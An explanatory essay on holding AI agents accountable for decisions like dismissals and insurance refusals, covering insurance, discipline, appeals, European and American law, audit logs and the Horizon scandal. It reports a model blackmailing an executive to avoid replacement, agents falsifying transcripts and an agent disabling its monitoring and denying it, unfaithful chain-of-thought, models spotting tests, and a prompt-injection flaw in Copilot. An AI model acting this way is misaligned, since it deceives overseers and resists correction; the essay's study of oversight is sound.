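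Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as private regulators. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped to finance the criminals. AI insurers face the same temptation to attract customers by scrutinising them less. Big "I" reports that Testudo's policy wouldn't involve "invasive, time-consuming audits", which isn't obviously good for safety.

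Insurers also struggle to tell what they are insuring. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that it wasn't always clear whether a customer used AI. A company with weak controls has more reason to buy cover than a careful one, and any company may take less care once an insurer bears the loss. Insurers usually deal with these problems by inspecting the risk and making the customer pay part of each claim. AI agents are harder to inspect, and James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, identifies their thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the central difficulty in pricing cover for them.

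CSIS accepts that letting insurers set safety standards is somewhat uncomfortable, since nobody elected them and they needn't consider the public interest beyond their own losses, but argues that detailed legislation often arrives too late or not at all. That argument is fair for harms that produce large insurance claims. It is weaker when an agent wrongly refuses thousands of people £50 each, because few of them will sue and the insurer may never notice.

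Insurers have one strong means of enforcement, refusing a claim, but it operates after the harm. Halbreich warns that what a company discloses about its AI governance in an insurance application can become a warranty, a promise whose breach may let the insurer refuse a claim. If an employer writes that a trained person reviews every dismissal, and the records later show approvals in batches, a second or two apart, the insurer may have grounds to refuse payment. That would punish the employer for its false assurance, but the dismissed worker would also lose if the employer couldn't afford the compensation.

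## Discipline, dismissal and appeal

An insurance payment compensates the person harmed but doesn't improve the next decision. Employers use personnel procedures to do that. They check a manager's references, put her on probation, supervise her, warn her, retrain her and, if nothing helps, dismiss her. These steps give the employer information about the manager, deter her from misconduct, correct her mistakes or remove her from the job. Each step has a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

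| Step | What it mainly achieves with a human manager | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| References | Information about past work | Evaluations, meaning tests before the agent starts |
| Probation | Information, and easy removal | Staged permissions |
| Supervision | Information and some deterrence | Monitoring |
| Warning | Deterrence and correction | Changed instructions |
| Retraining | Correction | Further training of the model |
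| Dismissal | Removal, and deterrence of colleagues | Rollback to an earlier version, or withdrawal |

### References and probation

A reference describes how someone behaved in a real job, but it usually comes from a former boss, who may leave out the worst. The deployer of an AI agent can run an evaluation instead. A retail chain could give a dismissal agent 300 old cases, including the stockroom worker's, and count its mistakes. Unlike an employer assessing a job applicant, it could also run one case fifty times, or change only the worker's age and see whether the answer changes.

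An agent can make no mistakes in a test and still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, its chance of making no mistakes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so an agent that gets all 300 cases right could still have an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent handling 200 insurance claims an hour around the clock would make about 48 wrong decisions a day.

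Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Employers use probation partly because job applicants, too, know when they are being interviewed.

Probation lets an employer watch someone do the real work while dismissing them is still easy. In Britain, most employees can't claim unfair dismissal until they have worked for two years, a period that falls to six months in January 2027. A deployer can do something similar by expanding an agent's permissions in stages, and an agent builds up a record much faster than a new manager does. The agent might first draft decisions that staff compare with their own, then settle claims under £100, then claims under £1,000.

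The limits at each stage have to be technical. An agent that is told to spend less than £100 but has access to the whole bank account can still spend more, so it isn't really on probation. The deployer also needs to repeat some of the stages whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the earlier record describes a different system. This differs from employment, where a manager doesn't have to go back on probation after a training course.

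### Supervision

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how supervision becomes difficult even in a small business. The company's staff could check almost every exchange between its vending-machine agents and their customers by hand, but they couldn't keep up with the agents' other output, such as their reasoning, messages to each other and commands to other software. The company therefore set up other AI agents to monitor the vending-machine agents.

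An automated monitor can handle the volume of an agent's decisions, but it may miss the same errors if it runs the same model. It also loses a side benefit of human supervision, where a manager takes more care because her boss might be looking. Monitoring only helps if a person or a program acts on what it finds.

### Why a warning doesn't deter an agent

Employers usually increase the penalty with each offence. Under the University of South Alabama's *7.6 Disciplinary Guidelines*, unapproved absence leads to a written warning the first time, anything from a written warning to three days' suspension the second time, and dismissal the third. With a warning, the employer tells the employee what was wrong, threatens a worse penalty, and creates a record that helps justify a later dismissal. A deployer can correct an AI agent by changing its instructions and can create a record by keeping a log,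 but it has no good substitute for the threat.

Deterrence depends on what the decision-maker expects to lose. Suppose a manager can save £100 worth of time by skipping a dismissal hearing. If she has a 5% chance of being caught, and a disciplinary record would cost her £10,000 in future pay, her expected loss is £500, so she is better off holding the hearing. An AI agent has no pay to lose, so its expected loss is zero however likely it is to be caught. Its deployer can instead set up the software to block any dismissal letter until a hearing has been held.

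Threats in an agent's instructions don't seem to help much. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke and colleagues at Wharton tested several models on difficult exam questions, with prompts that offered tips or threatened punishments, including a report to HR. The threats and tips generally made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

A threat of replacement might even do harm. Lynch and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one test, the model found out that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived and newer models may behave differently, so this doesn't show that office agents will resist replacement. But a deployer has little to gain from telling an agent that it may be replaced.

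An agent may write as if it had something at stake. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, answered critics in April 2026 in a post titled *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote, "If this store fails, it's my failure," although the money at stake belonged to Andon Labs.

### Whether a correction lasts

Changing an agent's instructions takes minutes and often works. But instructions affect the agent only while they are in its context, the text the model is working from. On a long job, the surrounding software may shorten or drop older text, and a rule can disappear with it. Further training changes the model itself, so the correction no longer depends on instructions staying in the context. Training is slower, though, and usually only the developer can change the model that all its customers share.

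The best recent evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which tested several ways of correcting older Claude models that had misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores on it but didn't improve their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

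The first result is like what happens when a manager learns what the auditors ask and changes nothing else. The second suggests that a correction lasts better if the model learns something more general than the right answers. However, these were experiments on older models, not records of agents at work.

Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, is less optimistic about current practice. He writes in his *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that can do better, so the two accounts are compatible.

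Later training can also undo earlier training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A deployer could weaken a vendor's model in this way without noticing when training it on its own files.

A deployer shouldn't accept that a fault is fixed just because the system now handles the case that went wrong. If an AI claims agent refused people because it couldn't read handwritten notes, the insurer should also test it on photographed receipts and badly scanned forms. The insurer should keep all of those cases and run them again after every update.

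### Withdrawing one copy and repairing all of them

Dismissing a manager removes her and her habits from the organisation, but withdrawing an AI agent can leave the same model in use elsewhere. If the retail chain shuts down a faulty dismissal agent in Leeds, copies of its model may still be answering customers in Bristol and dismissing workers at a competitor. The chain might even replace the agent with another vendor's product that has different instructions but runs on the same model and keeps the fault.

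AI agents are easier to correct than human staff. If a chain discovers that its 300 store managers are making the same mistake, it has to retrain all of them, and some won't absorb the training. A developer can correct a model once and deliver the correction to every customer who uses it.

OpenAI showed how quickly a faulty model update can be reversed in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. Three days later it began a rollback, which restored the earlier behaviour for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, though the fault had reached them just as efficiently.

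The advantage has limits. Some business customers stay on a fixed version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly, and they don't get the correction until they switch versions. Developers can't recall models that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers. They also can't correct a fault in a deployer's own instructions. And a rollback changes only future decisions, so someone still has to find the people the agent wrongly dismissed or refused.

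### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs studies how AI agents fail when they run real businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports.

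Luna also wrote an employee handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Andon Labs said the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late, and Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna also withdrew permission for a snack run on the company card, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no contractual action. It had also told staff not to worry too much about lateness,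 according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME magazine's report.

People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna still proposed only a warning at first, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. After a member of staff replied that formal conversations had already taken place, Luna reviewed the history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna recommended doing this in a conversation, so a human told the employee, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The Pirate Wires reporter also confirmed the dismissal with a co-worker.

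Andon Labs wrote that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human, and that Luna had needed "a nudge". That description seems fair, but it may understate the human role, since people noticed the problem, asked a leading question, supplied the missing facts and made the final decision.

The most important protections came from the humans at Andon Labs, the staff's formal employer. The company gives staff guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that it would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision. Luna contributed a clear written rule and a good deal of patience. That patience was partly a failure to keep count, and could have been unfair to colleagues if they had to cover the missing hours.

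The company that reviewed the recommendation had also prompted it, a weakness the stockroom worker's lawyer would recognise. A British tribunal might also have asked why a worker whose boss had been so relaxed about lateness didn't get a clear final warning. The Next Web describes a review before the dismissal but no appeal after it.

Most of the failure was in counting late arrivals, which doesn't need intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that since September 2026 the American retailer Target has given store and warehouse staff a quarter of a point for arriving more than eight minutes late and one point for missing a shift without approval. A sample policy from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, sets a verbal warning at ten points, a written one at 15 and dismissal at 20. Ordinary software can apply rules like these and would have alerted somebody to the third late arrival.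 It would make sense to let it do the counting and leave the agent, or preferably a person, to ask why the employee was late.

Andon Labs then replayed the decision, which no personnel department could do with a human manager. It gave the same history to seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models were generally more consistent in choosing dismissal. Three runs is very few, since a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing so three times in a row. Still, the replays suggest that whether an employee keeps a job can depend on which model the employer bought. Press accounts disagree on which model made the original decision, with The Star naming Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web naming Claude Sonnet 4.6.

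Luna's search for a replacement also tested references and probation as safeguards. The candidate had changed jobs often and missed the first interview, but all 21 replays recommended hiring. After Andon Labs brought up the dismissed employee's conduct, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any referees but still arranged a paid trial shift and recommended the candidate again. It knew what the safeguards were for but didn't treat them as binding. Andon Labs finally made one successful reference a condition of hiring, and didn't hire the candidate when none came.

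Barmann calls the shop partly a stunt, and Andon Labs benefits from the attention. One dismissal at an experimental shop with a handful of staff is also weak evidence about agents in general. But the account is more believable because the company published details that make its agent look forgetful and easily led.

### What an appeal is for

Appeals give people a second hearing and the organisation free information about its mistakes, since those who appeal have a strong reason to find them.

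Canadian Labour Reporter's *Termination Excessive for Alleged Abandonment of Employment* (2011) describes a warehouse worker, J.M., whose employer had a rule that three consecutive days of unauthorised absence meant immediate dismissal. She went home sick during a shift and returned two weeks later with a doctor's note. The company dismissed her, and her union challenged the dismissal as too severe. An AI agent that remembered every rule in its handbook could easily make the same decision. J.M.'s case needed someone who could consider the doctor's note and decide that the rule shouldn't apply.

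Sending an appeal back to the AI agent that made the decision is nearly useless unless the worker has new evidence, because the agent will probably repeat any error it made the first time. A human reviewer needs the same time, evidence and authority as someone who approves an agent's decisions.

Appeals reveal errors only if people appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, studied refusals by private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a programme mainly for people over 65. In 2023 the insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.7% of the refusals, but won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the 81.7% rate can't be applied to all refusals. But an insurer that looked only at the number of appeals would have badly underestimated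 how many of its refusals were wrong.

An AI agent might make 200 decisions an hour, 2% of them wrong. If 5% of the people it wrongs appeal and half of them win, the company can expect one successful appeal for every 2,000 decisions, or about every ten hours. But if each appeal takes 30 days, the agent will make another 144,000 decisions before the first result, and about 2,880 of them will be wrong.

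The company can shorten the delay by looking for patterns in appeals as they arrive, before they are decided. If eleven people complain in one morning that the agent ignored a doctor's note, someone should check the agent that afternoon. Once a reviewer confirms the fault, the company can search its records for everyone else affected. Correcting only the cases of those who appealed would leave most of the harm in place. If a human manager had made the decisions, this search would mean rereading years of files, but for an agent's decisions it may take an hour if the company kept the records.

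### European law and the Uber and Ola rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the main European basis for challenging automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as dismissal clearly does. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

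Much depends on whether a decision was solely automated. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing companies. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that a specialist team had examined the cases, and the court accepted that the decisions weren't solely automated. Ola's system, however, had deducted money from drivers for invalid trips without human involvement, and the court ordered the company to explain how the system made these deductions.

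The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of the Uber ruling in April 2023. It found that human involvement in closing the accounts was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It also ordered both companies to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them, and ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers an adequate explanation.

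An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". It needs to show what the reviewer knew and could change. The ruling binds only the parties to that dispute, but it fits the guidance of European privacy regulators, who had said for years that token human involvement doesn't count.

The EU's highest court has extended the protection in two ways. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a company that calculates a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software scores job applicants, as *Mobley v. Workday* may under American law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement. For many high-risk uses, Article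 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but relaxed this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make solely automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. If an agent had dismissed the stockroom worker, he would have these rights as well as his internal appeal and tribunal claim.

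### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, should give people who drive or deliver for an app stronger rights than other workers. It covers digital platforms that organise work, whether the people doing it are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss it. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing with proper reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

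Two less prominent rules cover problems that ordinary appeals don't address. After a decision that infringed someone's rights, the platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the automated system or no longer using it. The platform also can't dismiss or punish the staff who oversee the system for doing that job, including when they override its decisions. This protection matters more than further training for an employee who has to stop a profitable but faulty agent.

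A retailer that employs its own shop staff isn't a digital labour platform, so its workers don't get these rights. Even platform workers may have to wait if their government missed the deadline.

### American state rules

Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason isn't an unlawful one, such as race. They often have no legal right to an internal appeal, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. State rules on AI are therefore giving many workers procedures they never had when a person made the decision.

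An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bars uses of AI that result in discrimination. A worker who knows that AI was involved has a better idea of what to ask, but the law doesn't provide an appeal.

Colorado passed a more ambitious act in 2024. It would let people correct wrong data behind an adverse decision and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed its start to June 2026 and argued about rewriting it, so Colorado workers may not get the rights in the original text. That text still shows what an American appeal right might look like.

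California's SB 947 prohibits dismissing people on AI output alone. Andon Labs would probably have complied with it, because its staff knew about the earlier conversations with the employee and didn't have to rely on Luna's account of them.

From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations apply to existing uses of automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including dismissal. Businesses must give notice before using it and explain its role to people who ask. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output and has the authority to overturn the decision. Many employers will presumably find an appeal easier than running a separate manual process for everyone who opts out. The regulations apply mainly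 to companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or large amounts of personal data, so they probably wouldn't cover a shop the size of Andon Market.

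## Records and explanations of a decision

Anyone who reviews an appeal, defends a lawsuit or assesses an insurance claim first has to find out how the decision was made. An audit trail is the set of records that makes this possible. Nobody designs one for most human decisions, so the evidence consists of whatever the people involved happened to write down and what they remember.

### What people and agents leave behind

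Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company refuses a household claim. The written record consists of a short note in the claims system, an email asking her supervisor, "Looks gradual to me, decline?", and perhaps the minutes of a weekly meeting about difficult cases. The rest of her reasoning is in her memory, and the insurer can ask her about it, as can the customer's lawyer if the case goes to court.

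A claims handler's explanation of her own decision is weaker evidence than it seems. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. The claims handler could likewise be sincere but wrong about why she didn't believe a customer.

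An AI agent can leave a much fuller record of a decision than a person can. The software around it can save every document it read and every action it took, with exact times, as well as its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. But questioning the agent later adds little, because it can only write a new explanation based on those records, much as a person might guess at a colleague's reasons after reading the case file.

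The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in US federal courts, wrote in May that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Its draft Rule 707 would make anyone who presents AI output without an expert witness prove that it came from reliable methods, and they would ordinarily still need an expert. The committee has held the draft back for further study. The rule would cover only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it might apply to an agent's assessment that a leak was gradual, but probably not to a log entry showing when the agent sent a letter.

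### Which records to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would reveal them. The fault may lie in the system itself, for example in its training or standing instructions. It may lie in the circumstances, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Or the agent may have handled the task badly, perhaps by overlooking a document. Their recommendations include these records:

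- the prompts, meaning the agent's standing instructions and the particular request;
- the exact model version and its settings;
- each tool call, such as a database search or a payment, and its result;
- the chain of thought;
- the agent's permissions, and whose login it used;
- changes to the surrounding software, which carries information between the model and its tools.

In their scheme, a log of software changes helps identify only faults in the system, and a user's prompt helps identify only problems in the circumstances. The chain of thought can help identify all three kinds of cause, so it is the most useful single record and the one an investigator is most likely to trust too much.

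Outsiders rarely get these records. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, since fixed, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information what had happened, but not why the model followed the instructions. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to explain that.

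### One refused claim

Suppose a burst pipe brings down a customer's kitchen ceiling, and she claims £4,800 from her insurer, with photographs and a plumber's report. Four minutes later, the insurer's AI agent refuses the claim because the damage looks gradual and her policy covers only sudden leaks. She appeals, and the insurer opens its records of the decision.

In its chain of thought, the agent wrote that the customer had supplied no plumber's report, but the tool log shows that she had. The agent requested the file, waited five seconds and got an error message. The previous Thursday, the vendor had cut the waiting time from thirty seconds to five.

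| Record | What it shows in this case | What the insurer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The insurer had told the agent to treat missing evidence as not supplied | Whether the agent followed its instructions |
| Model version and settings | The model hadn't changed for two months | Whether a model update caused the refusal, and which version to test |
| Tool calls and results | The agent requested the report and got an error | Whether the customer sent the report |
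| Chain of thought | The agent treated the report as missing and relied on stains in the photographs | Which facts to check first |
| Permissions and login | The agent could refuse claims under £5,000 alone, and did | Whether a person approved the refusal |
| Software changes | The vendor shortened the waiting time on Thursday | When the fault began, and so who else it affected |

Losing the tool log would do the most damage. In all the remaining records, the customer would appear to have sent nothing, so she would look careless or dishonest.

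With all six records, the insurer can find every refusal since Thursday in which a document request failed and reopen those claims the same afternoon. This is the best argument that agents could make organisations more accountable, and it is a good one as long as organisations keep these records and someone checks them.

A developer may not keep an AI agent's logs for long. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a set period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic by default stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a customer appealed an insurer's decision about a kitchen ceiling after six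 weeks, the developer's copy of the logs might be gone, so the insurer needs its own.

Text logs are cheap to store. An agent that settles 200 claims an hour around the clock and logs a megabyte of text for each would produce about 1.75 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Privacy is a harder problem, because the logs contain customers' bank details and sometimes their medical history. Data protection law requires companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it, so an insurer has to decide when to delete the logs, even if it restricts who can read them.

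### Actions under someone else's login

Even a complete log can record a decision under the wrong name. Suppose the insurer saves money by letting the agent use the account of Priya, a claims handler. If the log shows Priya refusing 1,600 claims overnight, everyone will realise that the agent refused them. But nobody can tell from the log which of them refused a claim at 11.20 on Tuesday, when both were working.

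A legal case can depend on whether Priya or the AI system made the decision. A European customer has rights against a solely automated decision that may not apply if Priya made it, and an insurer that promised human review may have to prove that it took place. Priya also needs protection from blame for refusals she never saw. If several agents share an account, the insurer can't tell which of them to correct.

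Ezell and colleagues want companies to record how an agent gained access to each tool, including whether it used the user's credentials, the developer's or an account it had created itself. The simplest way is to give each agent its own login and record separately who started it and who approved its decisions. This is easy in new software, but some older systems only have accounts meant for people.

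### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably made the difference, and researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

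In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mention a hint that changed their answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rate was often below 20%, the figure that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives for this study.

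Earlier work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) is more worrying for business decisions, because the models they tested sometimes gave answers that followed social stereotypes and justified them with other reasons. An agent that refuses claims from one neighbourhood more often could likewise justify every refusal by citing stains in the photographs.

Both models that Chen and colleagues tested are nearly two years old, and researchers haven't agreed on a newer figure. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, but the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The paper also notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The scoring method matters too, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues. A judge that is strict about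 what counts as mentioning a hint will find less faithfulness than a lenient one. An insurer therefore can't take a percentage from a paper and apply it to its own agent.

Stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If an agent has to add up forty receipts and apply three policy limits, it will probably need the written steps, and an investigator can check them. But a model may not need written reasoning to decide that a stain looks old, and judgements of that kind are often the ones customers dispute.

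The letter to the customer is further removed from the decision than the model's written reasoning is. That reasoning may mention a factor that the final answer leaves out, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines. Some developers show deployers only a summary of the chain of thought, so a deployer may never have had the original. A developer can also make the record worse unintentionally. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which training that penalised models for writing about cheating led them to hide it.

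An investigator should therefore treat the chain of thought as a witness statement. In the kitchen case it was false on the most important point, but it led the insurer to look for the plumber's report, and the tool log supplied the remaining evidence.

### Rerunning a decision

If no other record can confirm a stated reason, the insurer can test it by running the agent again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes one such test, in which the researcher changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the agent still refuses the kitchen claim after the insurer edits the stains out of the photographs, the stains probably weren't decisive.

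The same method can reveal a factor that the agent never mentioned, if someone thinks to test it. Suppose the customer suspects that her postcode counted against her. The insurer reruns the claim 200 times without changes and gets 130 refusals (65%). It then changes only the postcode, reruns the claim another 200 times and gets 90 (45%). The standard error of the difference, roughly the amount by which chance alone would often move it, is

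√(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049

The difference of 20 percentage points is about four times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. With only ten runs of each version, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the insurer could learn almost nothing from the same difference.

The 65% refusal rate is itself a problem. Given identical facts, the agent accepts this claim about a third of the time, so the customer was partly unlucky. Human claims handlers are surely inconsistent too, but their inconsistency is much harder to measure.

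Ezell and colleagues point out, however, that investigators may need the same model version and running environment as in the incident to rerun a decision. They also need the original settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words. Even then, one rerun may not reproduce the original result. The insurer learns from reruns how the agent tends to decide, but can only infer what happened in the incident.

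The insurer also has to give the agent the tool results from the log. If it reconnects the agent to the live document store after the vendor has repaired the fault, the agent will find the plumber's report and may approve the claim. The insurer could then wrongly conclude that the refusal was a fluke.

The most common obstacle to testing the model that made a decision will probably be that it is no longer available. Developers withdraw old versions, and some let customers request a model by a general name that points to a newer version every few months. Testing a newer version does not show how the original behaved. A company that expects to defend its decisions should record the exact version and ask the vendor how long it will stay available. If the developer lets customers download the model, the company can keep a copy.

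### Records an agent can change

An agent can alter the evidence that all of this relies on, and some agents have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined records from OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident. It found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent weakened the company's monitoring and then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

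These events at a developer were unusual, and most office agents probably never try anything similar. A more ordinary risk is that the agent writes the only record and leaves things out, as Luna did with most of the late arrivals at Andon Market.

Companies should have separate software record what the agent does, and store the log where the agent has no permission to edit it. To make later changes detectable, the logging software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company can send the latest hash to an outside party each night, so that even its own staff can't rewrite the log unnoticed.

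A hash can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. To check that, an investigator needs records that someone else holds, such as the bank's list of payments or the customer's copy of an email. Comparing these takes time, and an agent can produce a huge number of records. METR had so many that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

### The Horizon convictions

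When courts trust a computer's records too much, they can convict people wrongly, as happened in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. The Court of Appeal didn't quash her conviction until 2021.

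A change in the law made these cases easier to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Post Office was among those that wanted this changed, because a case could fail on a technicality. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

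In theory, a subpostmaster could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The customer with the kitchen ceiling would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale if the insurer produced only the agent's note that she had sent no report. She would have to prove a fault in a system she had never seen.

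The presumption has survived so far. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a test of reliability for evidence that someone could reasonably challenge. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that she withdrew the amendment after discussions in which the minister persuaded its supporters that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. The bill is now the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has talked of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

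Successive governments have worried that stricter rules on computer evidence would delay trials. Parallel Parliament records a former minister's argument that almost all criminal cases rely on such evidence to some extent, and that a trial could get stuck on whether a phone had stored a text message correctly. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied that other countries manage with stricter rules. He cited a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols.

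The Ministry of Justice has also argued that the real cause was "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" rather than the presumption, in a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing. This argument has some merit, since the Post Office knew of faults that it didn't disclose. But a presumption of reliability gives an organisation less reason to look for faults and a court less reason to ask about them.

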